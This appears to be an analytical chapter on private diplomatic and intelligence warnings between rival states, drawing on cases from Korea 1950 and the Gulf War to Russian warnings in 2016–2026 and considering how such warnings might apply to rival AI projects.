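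A CIA director runs spies and does not make foreign policy, but the job gives access that a diplomat may lack. Burns, in *Spycraft and Statecraft*, describes the leaders of China and Russia as personalistic autocrats who work within small, insular circles of advisers. Russia's security officials are close to that circle and stay in their jobs for a long time. Stephen Sestanovich, a former American ambassador-at-large, told Lindsay in *The CIA Director's Not-So-Secret Trip to Moscow* that Alexander Bortnikov has run the domestic security service, the FSB, since 2008. Sergei Naryshkin has run the foreign intelligence service, the SVR, since 2016. Ambassadors may know much less than these officials, as Dobrynin did about the missiles in Cuba.

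Intelligence chiefs also know the evidence behind a warning, including which parts of it would expose a source. An ambassador who reads out a prepared text can't safely go beyond it if the other side asks for proof.

Intelligence services meet secretly all the time, so both governments can later pass off a warning as routine business. A foreign minister's visit tends to raise hopes or fears of a settlement, whereas a spy chief can plausibly come with a message and no authority to bargain. Governments can choose to give spy chiefs a larger role, however, as President Bill Clinton's administration did when it used its CIA director, George Tenet, as a go-between with the Israelis and Palestinians.

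### The warnings of 2016

On 4 August 2016 Brennan had a scheduled call with Bortnikov, his main Russian contact on terrorism, mostly about Syria. Brennan told Congress in *Statement of John O. Brennan* (2017) that he first complained about the FSB harassing American diplomats, then raised media reports that Russia was trying to interfere in the presidential election. He warned that if Russia was doing so, the campaign would backfire with voters and destroy any near-term chance of better relations. Bortnikov twice denied that Russia was interfering but promised to tell President Vladimir Putin what Brennan had said.

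Brennan knew more than the newspapers had reported. He had gathered experts from three agencies in late July to study the Russian effort, and his secret briefings first made senior officials worry about it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. By citing only press reports, he protected his sources but also left Bortnikov with nothing specific to explain.

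President Barack Obama repeated the warning to Putin in person on 5 September, at a summit in Hangzhou, with only interpreters present. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told the committee that Obama had deliberately left the consequences open. Putin denied everything and accused the United States of meddling in Russian elections.

On 7 October Rice summoned the Russian ambassador and gave him a written message from Obama to Putin. The message was more specific, threatening economic damage far beyond anything Russia had yet seen. Shortly afterwards the American government publicly blamed Russia for hacking political organisations. Putin answered about a week later. Rice called his reply more denial, notable only because he had felt the need to mention that Russia was still a nuclear power.

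The last warning, which press reports date to 31 October, went over a previously unused "cyber hotline". The two governments had agreed in 2013 that their nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange messages about missiles and arms control, would also handle dangerous computer incidents. Rice did not regard using the line as an escalation. It answered Russia's frequent objection that Washington was bypassing official channels. Each side sent four messages, but only three of the eight were substantive. Moscow again denied involvement and said it had suffered some of the same attacks.

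Obama's officials thought the warnings had worked. Rice said they had seen no new hacking before the election and had reason to believe that Russia could have done more. Avril Haines, her deputy, credited Obama's talk with Putin for stopping Russia from manipulating the vote itself.

Later evidence cast doubt on the warnings' effect. In October, Russian military intelligence officers looked for weaknesses in county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Days before the election, they sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to Florida election officials and organisations. The release of stolen emails and the covert social media campaign also continued. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity". Haines could still be right about the vote count, but American agencies had said publicly that altering it by hacking would be extremely difficult,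 and that difficulty may be why Russia didn't do it.

Washington also held back from punishing Russia before the election because it feared provoking something worse. On 29 December it sanctioned nine Russian people and organisations, including Bortnikov's FSB.

### Burns in Moscow, November 2021

Russia's campaign to interfere in the US election was already under way when Brennan called in 2016. Five years later, Burns reached Moscow more than three months before the invasion of Ukraine he had come to prevent. He had been ambassador there and had known Putin when Putin was fairly accessible. By 2021 Putin was isolated on the Black Sea coast, and Burns had to settle for a phone call even though he had flown to Moscow to speak to him, according to the Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), which reprints a Guardian investigation.

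Burns and the American ambassador met Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's most hawkish advisers, and told him that they knew about the invasion plan and that the West would respond severely. According to the military analyst Dara Massicot (2023), Patrushev said nothing about an invasion but looked the Americans in the eye, which Burns took to mean that the Russian military could do as it pleased.

Putin did not deny the plan either. Over a secure Kremlin line, he calmly complained that Washington had ignored Russia's security concerns and said that Ukraine was not a real country (RealClearHistory, *How West Botched Putin's March to War in Ukraine*, 2022). The Kremlin told the public only that the two men had discussed regional conflicts and the crisis in relations (The Moscow Times, *Putin, CIA Chief Discuss ‘Regional Conflicts’*, 2021).

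Burns told President Biden that Moscow had decided to invade. Washington began warning the world publicly soon afterwards, and Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Burns's warning did not stop the invasion, but he learned a good deal from Putin's failure to deny the plan. Brennan had little to report after Bortnikov's denials in 2016, since Russia would have denied the charge whether or not it was guilty.

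Putin probably understood the message and believed that sanctions would follow. Burns says the Russians believed that their chance to dominate Ukraine was slipping away. Even a believable threat of economic pain may not stop a government that thinks waiting will leave it permanently worse off. A government that expected to lose a race for advanced AI could feel the same way about pausing its own project.

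### Ankara and Beijing

In the autumn of 2022, as Russian forces retreated in Ukraine, American intelligence learned that senior Russian officials had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. On 14 November Burns met Naryshkin in Ankara. DW's *US and Russian spy chiefs hold talks in Ankara* (2022) describes the meeting as the most senior face-to-face contact between the two governments since the invasion. Burns went to deliver a message about the consequences of using nuclear weapons and the risks of escalation "to strategic stability" (Al-Monitor's *US, Russian spy chiefs meet in Turkey over Ukraine war*).

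A White House official stressed that Burns was not negotiating anything and that Washington had briefed Kyiv in advance, Cyprus Mail reported. The statement was probably meant for Ukraine as much as for Russia, because a secret meeting between the two spy chiefs could easily have looked like a deal made without Ukraine. Burns's mandate was slightly broader than it sounded, since the White House also expected him to raise the cases of two Americans in Russian custody.

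The secret meeting became public the same day, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported it. The White House then confirmed it, and the Kremlin said little except that the United States had initiated it.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but Burns was one of several people telling it not to. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had been talking privately for months to Patrushev and to Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser. The American defence secretary and top general had both spoken to their Russian counterparts in October. It is also unclear how close Russia came to using a nuclear weapon. Putin took no part in the discussions that American intelligence picked up, and American officials disagreed about whether those discussions showed any intent. The Pentagon repeatedly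 said it saw no sign of imminent use.

When Burns met Naryshkin, Russia had already withdrawn from the city of Kherson without using a nuclear weapon to hold it. The meeting may have reinforced a decision Moscow had already made.

Burns also travelled secretly to Beijing in May 2023, when relations were still poor after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. American officials later said he had met Chinese intelligence officials and stressed the need to keep intelligence channels open. The trip shows that the CIA can reach Beijing when ordinary diplomacy has stalled. No public account mentions a threat, so the trip doesn't show how Chinese leaders would respond to a warning delivered that way.

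### Incendiary parcels in 2024

In July 2024 parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire at a transport company in Poland and at DHL sites in Leipzig and Birmingham. They contained magnesium, which makes fires much harder to put out, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Polish PM accuses Russia of targeting civilian aircraft with incendiary parcels*. A Polish prosecutor said the senders were testing a route for parcels ultimately bound for the United States and Canada (ABC News' *Western officials suspect Russia was behind a plot to put incendiary packages*).

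LRT's *Biden's aides warned Putin about sending incendiary parcels from Vilnius* (2025) reported that secret intelligence convinced White House officials in August that Russia planned to start such fires aboard cargo planes. The officials did not know whether Putin had ordered the plot or even knew of it, according to The Independent. Biden therefore had Sullivan and Burns warn several of Putin's top aides that the United States would hold Russia responsible for "facilitating terrorism" if the sabotage caused mass casualties. They did not specify the US response but said it would take the shadow war between the two countries to a new level, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site.

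Sullivan's part in this is better documented. He held a series of calls with Ushakov, the first about a suspected Russian plot to kill the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall.

All these accounts of the warnings come from one New York Times report of January 2025, which relied on unnamed officials (The Kyiv Independent, *Biden's aides warned Putin against Russia's plot to smuggle incendiary devices*). The evidence for the fires is much broader. Polish prosecutors investigated them, and in January 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly accused Russia of planning acts of terrorism in the air.

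No such parcel is known to have brought down a plane. But the United States tightened its screening of incoming cargo in the same month that it sent the warnings, so it is hard to tell whether the screening or the warnings prevented a crash. Even if Putin's aides did pass on the first warning, American officials were worried again by October, when the homeland security secretary pressed airlines to take further precautions.

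### Ratcliffe in Moscow, August 2026

On 25 August 2026, Ratcliffe flew from Latvia to Moscow in a C-17, a large military transport plane, and Russian bloggers reported its route before it landed. Sestanovich thinks the visibility was deliberate, since the CIA has less conspicuous aircraft. He suggests that the administration wanted to reach Russia's wider elite, nervous European allies and a Congress that was considering tougher sanctions on Russia. Latvia's prime minister, who had met Ratcliffe on the way, called the visit a very good signal.

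Reports differ on what Ratcliffe told Moscow. Meduza's *CIA director visited Moscow to warn Kremlin against attacking NATO countries* (2026) cites sources who told Politico and the Wall Street Journal that he had come mainly to warn Russia against attacking Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. One also said he had demanded an end to Russian support for Iran. RFE/RL's *CIA Chief's Moscow Trip Meant To Warn Russia Off Baltic Attack* and ABC News' *CIA director warned Russia not to attack NATO countries during Moscow trip* (2026) give similar accounts of the NATO warning from their own sources. But a Russian source told the independent outlet Agentstvo that Ratcliffe had urged Moscow to end the war in Ukraine quickly because its position was getting worse. According to later reports, he proposed a summit between Trump, Putin and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

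He could have done all of these things in one day. If he did, he gave up one of the advantages of sending a spy chief, because he was bargaining as well as warning, and Naryshkin or Bortnikov could report whichever part they preferred.

Trump then made the warning less clear by calling the trip "semi-routine" and saying that it had nothing to do with Russian aggression against NATO or with Iran. He may have meant to let Putin comply quietly, but a Russian official could equally have concluded that Trump did not stand behind the threat. Naryshkin also played down the meeting, saying there was "nothing special" about it and that he talked to foreign spy chiefs almost every week (The Moscow Times' *Russian Spy Chief Says Meeting With CIA Director Was ‘Nothing Special’* (2026)). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported that in September he described the tone as businesslike and friendly.

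### Getting past the counterpart

Ratcliffe met Naryshkin and Bortnikov but not Putin. According to Agentstvo's source, Putin had set aside time for a meeting but dropped the idea after aides briefed him on the message (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026)). Trump's personal envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had met Putin on their visits. A spy chief therefore mainly gets access to other spy chiefs, and the leader can avoid an unwelcome message by having them receive it instead.

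The counterpart may also have reasons to soften the warning when passing it on. Brennan complained about the treatment of American diplomats to Bortnikov, whose agency was mostly responsible for it. Bortnikov promised to tell Putin about the election warning, but Washington could not check what he said. Obama repeated that warning himself a month later.

Using several messengers, as Biden did over the parcels, reduces this risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each aide has a 60% chance of passing on a warning accurately. If the sender tells three aides who decide independently, the chance that at least one passes it on accurately is about 94%. But aides who all fear the same leader's temper may all soften the message in the same way, and the chance would then be closer to 60%.

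A warning about an AI project might lose more of its meaning on its way to a country's leaders than a warning about an invasion would. A Chinese intelligence chief would immediately understand a warning that troops were massing on a border, but he might need engineers to explain why a particular training run was dangerous, and the engineers best able to explain it could be the ones running it.

Intelligence chiefs also invite suspicion because deception is part of their job. A target may wonder whether the warning is meant to make it reveal something, for instance by checking on a secret project or moving it. Even at home, people can suspect officials of using intelligence for political ends. When Obama's officials briefed congressional leaders on Russian interference in September 2016, Senator Mitch McConnell told the "security people" to be careful that they were not "getting used", according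 to one of the officials present.

Evidence can ease such distrust, but Brennan revealed almost nothing, to protect his sources, and got a flat denial. Burns was more open with Patrushev and told him that American intelligence knew of the invasion plan, as The Cipher Brief also reports. This was easier because the troops were visible in satellite images.

### Did Russia hold back?

| Warning | Russian reply | What happened next | Other possible reasons for restraint |
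|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference, 2016 | Repeated denials | Interference continued; no known change to vote counts | Vote counts were very hard to alter |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2021 | No denial, a list of grievances | Full-scale invasion | None needed |
| Nuclear use, 2022 | No substantive public reply | No nuclear use | Other warnings; Russia may never have been close |
| Parcels on planes, 2024 | Not publicly known | No plane known to be lost | Tighter cargo screening |
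| Attack on a NATO country, 2026 | "Nothing special" | Too early to judge | Russia may not have planned one |

American intelligence thought that Putin might test NATO with a limited attack within the next few years, so a few months of restraint would be little evidence that Ratcliffe's trip had worked. Two of the four older warnings were followed by restraint, and both were against a drastic new step by Russia. The clearest failure was a warning about a war that Putin seems to have already decided on, and the 2016 warnings were meant to stop a campaign that he was denying. This fits the view that deterrence is easier than compellence, though four cases cannot establish it.

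Who delivered the warning seems to have mattered less. In 2022 and 2024 several people carried the same warning, including Burns, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether his version counted for more than Sullivan's. On his November 2021 mission, Burns had almost every advantage an intelligence chief can offer. He knew Russia well, his intelligence was accurate, and he spoke to Putin himself. Putin heard him out but still invaded Ukraine.

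## How exact should the threatened punishment be?

When Biden's aides warned the Kremlin about incendiary parcels in 2024, they said exactly what they objected to but not what the United States would do about it. A warning can be vague about either the forbidden act or the penalty, and the effects differ.

Leaving the forbidden act vague usually hurts the sender. Beijing could not easily tell which sales counted as "material support" for Russia, but it knew what a ban on weapons and ammunition covered.

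There are better reasons to leave the penalty open. The sender may not have chosen one yet, or its allies may not have agreed to it. If the sender names a penalty, the target can decide that the forbidden act is worth the punishment, or prepare defences against it. Leaving the penalty open also lets the sender fit its response to the circumstances, which may mean doing very little. James Baker, secretary of state under President George H. W. Bush, called this practice calculated ambiguity. His use of it against Iraq in 1991 is the best-documented case.

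### The warning to Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave. On 9 January, US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and offered him a letter from President Bush to Saddam Hussein. In the letter, which the White House (1991) later released, Bush demanded a complete withdrawal and forbade Iraq to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields, or commit terrorism against any member of the coalition. He wrote that if Iraq did such things, Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" and Iraq would pay "a terrible price", but he did not specify what the punishment would be.

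According to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, January 9, 1991*, Aziz refused the letter because he thought its language was improper between world leaders, and the Iraqi embassy in Washington also refused it. The White House published it on 12 January, after an earlier version had reached the press.

Baker was more specific in conversation with Aziz, according to his memoirs, which the political scientist Scott Sagan quotes in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan 2000). If Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, he said, the American people would demand vengeance, and the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that Iraq might provoke a nuclear response.

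Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation, even for a chemical or biological attack, according to the memoir he wrote with Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser. Baker dates the decision to a December meeting at Camp David and adds that there was "obviously no reason to inform the Iraqis of this". Bush and Scowcroft say they avoided even unspoken nuclear threats, because it is bad practice to threaten something you don't intend to do. That claim is hard to reconcile with Baker's account of Geneva. Bush apparently never told the Defense Department about his decision, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

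The penalty Bush did choose was fairly exact. He wrote in *National Security Directive 54* (1991), a secret White House order of 15 January, that if Iraq committed any of the three forbidden acts, replacing its leadership would become an explicit American objective. He also left open further punishment.

### What Iraq did anyway

Iraq had often used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, but it did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition. Its troops did set fire to oil wells throughout Kuwait, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. Bush ended the war once Kuwait was free and left Saddam in power. If the letter prevented a chemical attack, we need to explain why it didn't prevent the other two acts, which Bush forbade in the same paragraph.

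Some Iraqis did believe American threats. Wafic al-Samarrai, who ran Iraqi military intelligence, said he and others had told Saddam that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. In 1995 senior Iraqi officials told UN inspectors much the same. The Federation of American Scientists also considers fear of retaliation the most likely explanation, citing interrogations of senior Iraqi officers. Sagan is suspicious of the officials' accounts. He argues that by 1995 Saddam could win sympathy abroad as a victim of nuclear threats, and that he would rather tell his commanders he had saved Iraq from a nuclear attack than admit he had feared for himself.

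Records that American forces captured after 2003 weaken the case further. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) reports that a few days after the Geneva meeting, Saddam ordered his aides to have chemical and germ warheads ready for use against Saudi and Israeli cities, but only if "we are obliged". He seems to have been saving them to protect his regime. After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq had not used them because the war had not threatened its sovereignty. He also claimed not to know that Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons, though Iraq's minutes of the meeting closely match Baker's account.

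The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises a talk by the researcher David Palkki, who found that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to the invasion of Kuwait itself. Saddam also believed that Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes from the Iraqi records that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter that also uses the Iraqi records, allows that deterrence may have mattered more, since Iraqi leaders prepared for a nuclear strike in case they misjudged what would provoke one.

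A threat influences its target only to the extent that the target expects to fare worse by defying it than by obeying. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Saddam saw a 40% chance that the Americans would try to overthrow him if he didn't use chemical weapons, and a 50% chance if he did. Baker's threat would then have added only ten percentage points to the danger. Baker had weakened this threat by earlier threatening to remove the regime if Iraq stayed in Kuwait. A promise to leave the regime in power if it didn't use chemical weapons might have given Saddam a stronger reason for restraint, but it would also have made staying in Kuwait look safer.

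*Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the CIA's 2004 report on Iraq's weapons, says Saddam believed that his weapons had stopped the coalition from going beyond Kuwait. Bush broke no rule by sparing him, but he did not impose a penalty that his own directive prescribed for the oil fires, and Saddam saw that restraint as successful Iraqi deterrence.

### The commitment trap

Bush did not feel bound to carry out his vague threat, but Sagan worries that another president might feel bound by one. He starts from the standard rule that deterrence succeeds when the harm from punishment, multiplied by its probability, exceeds what the target expects to gain. Even without a threat, the target can estimate much of that probability from the sender's interests, the damage the sender would suffer in return, its leader's general reputation and how legitimate the punishment would seem. A threat mainly changes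 another factor, which is how much the sender's reputation would suffer if it did nothing.

As in Fearon's theory, that damage makes the threat more believable. But if the target commits the forbidden act anyway, the sender is under more pressure to impose a punishment it may never have wanted. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10% chance that an enemy will use chemical weapons, and a 5% chance that the president will respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is 0.5%. If a threat halves the chance of a chemical attack to 5% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 40%, the overall chance of nuclear use rises to 2%, four times what it was without the threat.

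Sagan's main historical example is President Kennedy, whose warning of "the gravest issues" in September 1962 named no penalty. When Kennedy learned that the missiles were in Cuba, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He then made a much more exact threat in his televised speech of 22 October, saying the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack, requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Sagan points out that this threat would have pushed Kennedy towards nuclear war even if someone had launched a missile by accident.

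Officials in the Clinton administration hoped vague wording would let them avoid the trap. Sagan thinks they wanted deterrence without commitment, and that a threat adds little to deterrence unless it makes the president feel committed. He also doubts that a large government can stay vague for long. In 1991 the Marine commander in the Gulf told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made that up. In 1996 a Pentagon official said a nuclear bomb would be the weapon of choice against a suspected Libyan chemical plant. After an outcry, the Pentagon announced it was not considering nuclear weapons against the plant, which left less ambiguity than before.

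The Gulf War memoirs revealed that Bush was not planning to use nuclear weapons. As a result, a future president who only hints at using them may seem to be bluffing too, and may feel a need to be more explicit.

Sagan argues that the United States should promise conventional retaliation that is "certain, swift, and devastating", and say openly that it does not need nuclear weapons to carry it out. He admits this would give up some deterrence. More than two decades later, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan 2023), he was still arguing for replacing calculated ambiguity.

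The Gulf War fits Sagan's argument poorly. Bush made a vague threat, and when Iraq did two of the three things he had forbidden, he neither used nuclear weapons nor marched on Baghdad. The vagueness seems to have left him free to choose his response, as defenders of vague threats say it should. But he was also winning the war, so he could leave the oil fires unpunished without looking weak. That would have been harder if Iraq had just killed thousands of his soldiers with nerve gas.

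Kennedy's case is also disputable, because pressure from Republican senators might have forced him to respond whatever he had said in September. Snyder and Borghard found that publics seldom punish leaders for empty threats, which suggests that leaders are under less pressure to carry out their threats than they believe, though a leader who fears such punishment can still feel forced to act.

Other critics accept that a threat may bind the president but dispute that this is bad. David Gompert, a defence analyst, argued that nuclear retaliation for a biological attack would make anyone less likely to use such weapons again. Sagan answers that it could also persuade many other countries to build their own nuclear weapons. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais renewed the dispute after Sagan advocated a no-first-use policy in 2009. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation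 thought that Sagan rebutted most of Tertrais's objections but did not answer the one about the commitment trap.

Keeping the threat private should reduce the pressure on the sender to carry it out, but the sender can't count on it staying secret. Newspapers published Bush's letter within days.

### "Catastrophic consequences" in 2022

In September 2022 President Putin said in a televised address that his nuclear threats over Ukraine were not a bluff. The following Sunday Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in three television interviews that using nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia. He did not say whether these would be military, economic or diplomatic, but said American officials had "spelled out" more in private, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Warns Russia of ‘Catastrophic Consequences’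 if It Uses Nuclear Weapons* (2022).

The messages remain secret, but some of their content has come out. In *War* (2024), the journalist Bob Woodward describes an October 2022 call in which the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that nuclear use would make Washington reconsider all the limits it had set on its role in Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in a 2024 interview with the Guardian that the Americans had told Russia they would destroy its forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons if it set off a nuclear weapon, even without killing anyone. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, replied that the Americans had said no such thing.

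In Woodward's account, Austin's warning was still quite vague, since Washington could reconsider its limits and then keep most of them. In Sikorski's version, the United States threatened an exact conventional penalty that it could plausibly carry out, which is close to what Sagan recommends. If Sikorski is right, Washington told Moscow exactly what it would do while staying vague with everyone else. Biden could then have chosen a milder response without breaking a public promise, while the Russians still had something definite to fear.

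The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin’s Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* explains why a nuclear threat from Biden would have been worse. If Putin had still used a nuclear weapon, Biden would have had to respond with one or lose his credibility.

Russia did not use one, but there are several possible reasons besides the American warnings:

- Putin may have meant his threats only to slow Western arms deliveries. American officials said in September that they had seen no movement among Russia's 2,000 or so tactical nuclear weapons.
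- A small nuclear weapon might have achieved little against Ukrainian troops spread along a very long front.
- Russia's retreat from Kherson did not become a rout, so Putin never faced the kind of collapse that worried Washington most.
- China mattered more to Russia as its Western trade shrank, and in November Xi publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

Burns repeated the warning in Ankara that month. No public account describes Russia beginning to prepare a weapon and stopping after one of these conversations, which would be stronger evidence that the warnings worked.

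### Choosing between them

| | Exact penalty | Vague penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | High if the sender clearly has the means and would be willing to use them | Depends on what the target already expects |
| Freedom of action | Small, since any other response looks like a retreat or an escalation | Large, unless officials or leaks narrow it |
| Risk of misreading | The target may treat the penalty as a price worth paying | The target may expect too little, or fear something far worse |
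| Ease of retreat | Hard, especially if the threat leaks | Easier, since the sender can call a mild response the one it meant |

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts that Schelling advised a government that wants to be believed to tie its own hands, making it impossible or very damaging to back out. Threatening an exact penalty ties a government's hands more than threatening a vague one, so the exact threat is more credible largely because the government gives up some of its freedom to choose a response later.

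Sagan's rule shows that deterrence can work without uncertainty. Suppose a forbidden act is worth 10 to the target. If the target is 90% sure of a penalty of 12, it expects to lose 10.8 and will hold back. If the threat is vague, the result depends on what the target imagines. A nervous government that sees a 5% chance of losing 200 in a disaster and a 50% chance of losing 4 to sanctions expects to lose 12, and will also hold back. A calmer government that sees the same risk of sanctions but only a 1% chance of disaster expects to lose 4, and will go ahead.

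Frightening a nervous government is also dangerous. Saddam seems to have given a special missile unit authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so big that the Soviets and the Israelis both asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack. Hinting at the worst possible punishment gives the target more reason to delegate such authority, and gives the officers who hold it more reason to believe a false alarm.

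The evidence favours an exact penalty when the sender has already chosen one it would be willing to impose and the target can't defeat it by preparing. An exact threat worked in 2023 on the Chinese banks, which could see what American sanctions would do to them. Exactness also helps when the target already expects the worst, as Saddam did, because a limited threat tells it what it can still avoid. A vague penalty makes more sense when allies have not agreed on a response, when the punishment depends on surprise, or when the target can work out the penalty. Vagueness is a poor way to hide that the sender isn't willing to impose any penalty. Pakistan's General Zia could guess that Reagan was threatening to cut off aid, but he could also see why Reagan wouldn't do it.

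The sender could say exactly what it will do to an AI project without saying how. A rival told "We will disable this data centre" would know how much it stands to lose, but would not learn of a software flaw that its engineers could fix. The sender could also say what it will not do, such as attack the country's leaders or the computers that control its nuclear weapons. That would make the threat milder, but a rival told only of "grave consequences" might put its nuclear forces on alert when its data centre shut down.

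## When do private warnings fail or backfire?

On the night of 2–3 October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. The Americans crossed, and by late November China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. In 1965 Zhou's government sent Washington warnings over Vietnam, and American officials took them seriously. Both times the same premier was warning the same rival, so the differences between the cases may help explain why private warnings fail.

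### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By late September, an American-led United Nations force had routed the invaders, and President Truman had to choose between stopping at the 38th parallel, the old border, and going on to unify Korea. The United States had no diplomatic relations with China's year-old communist government, so Zhou Enlai sent his warning through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar.

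The message that reached Washington was clear. Webb's telegram to American embassies, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), reported that China would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Zhou may have been vaguer. The Wilson Center's summary of the Chinese record, *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), has him telling Panikkar that China would "take charge of the issue".

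But the warning came late. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, shows from American records that Truman had already authorised the crossing on 27 September. To comply, he would have had to halt a winning army.

Many American officials also thought Zhou was bluffing. The ambassador in Moscow called the warning a "ploy". The CIA had just told Truman not to trust warnings relayed by India, which it considered biased against American policy. Some officials mocked K. M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing, as "Panicky Panikkar" and suspected him of communist sympathies, according to the Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*.

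A more trusted messenger might not have helped, because the Americans also misjudged China. They assumed that Moscow controlled Beijing and that the Soviet Union, which had kept out of the fighting, would not push its ally into a war. They also expected Chinese leaders to weigh the military odds as Americans did. China had hardly any air force, and it had missed its best chance to intervene, when the UN force held only a corner of the peninsula. On 15 October the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, told Truman that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the border river and that his forces would slaughter them.

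A few officials judged better. The State Department's China office wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, thought it probably was a bluff but still recommended sending only South Koreans north, which would have met Zhou's condition whether or not he meant the threat.

China had given the doubters some evidence. Slantchev (*Feigning Weakness*, 2010) notes that China had not mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids, and that its troops entered Korea in complete secrecy. Soldiers had to freeze if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since a visible army might have stopped the Americans without a fight.

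Slantchev argues that a determined government wants its rival to think it is strong during the bargaining but weak once the war starts. If China had shown its army, the Americans would have been more likely to believe the warning, but they could also have bombed the troops on the road. China hid the army so that it could fight better if the warning failed.

The historian Chen Jian has argued instead that China's leaders wanted to fight, but their decision seems to have been less settled than that. Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, reported on 13 October that the leadership had again discussed whether to send troops and had agreed to do so even without Soviet air cover. Zhou had threatened to send them ten days earlier, before his government had finally decided to.

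### Vietnam, 1965

By the spring of 1965 the United States was bombing North Vietnam almost daily. On 2 April Zhou met Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was due to visit Washington, and gave him three points to pass on: China would not start a war with the United States, it meant what it said, and it was prepared. In the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from a Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Pakistani President Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou cites the ignored warning of 1950 as proof that China means what it says, and remarks that Pakistan, not India, is now the friend carrying the message. By 16 May he was telling Vietnamese visitors about a fourth point, that if the Americans extended the war to China, it would have no limits (the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965)).

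Khan's trip did not go ahead as planned, and it is unclear whether the message arrived. On 31 May China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, gave it to a British diplomat in Beijing. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the region and McGeorge Bundy's brother, told the British they could confirm to Chen that Washington had received it. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Bundy)*, he took Chen to mean that China would stay out of the war unless the United States attacked it, but would commit fully if it entered. He found nothing new in the substance, but was struck that Beijing had repeated a specific message and talked at such length, which suggested that it wanted a channel.

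That August, Bundy said in an interview that the chance of Chinese involvement "might become very great" if the United States tried to overthrow North Vietnam's government, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *U.S. Aims in Vietnam* (1965). The United States never invaded the North.

Several things had improved since 1950. China made up for Khan's missed trip by repeating its message through the British, whom Washington trusted far more than it had trusted Panikkar. China had also carried out its previous threat. This had affected British officials as early as February 1951, when Zhou made another statement about Asia. Penfield (1951) cabled from London that they thought the statement was mostly propaganda but were uneasy that he "may really mean what he says" this time too.

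China's limit in 1965 was also arguably unclear. Zhou told Khan that China would support Vietnam even if the war stayed outside China, whereas Chen seemed to say that only an attack on China would bring it into the war. Zhou's earlier line, at the 38th parallel, had been easy to find on a map.

The biggest difference may be what China demanded in each warning. In 1950 Truman would have had to give up a victory that seemed close. In 1965 the Americans had only to avoid attacking China, and by Zhou's own account they had already told Beijing they did not intend to. The CIA's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (1965) observed that the warnings did not stop Washington from bombing North Vietnam, which it did want to do.

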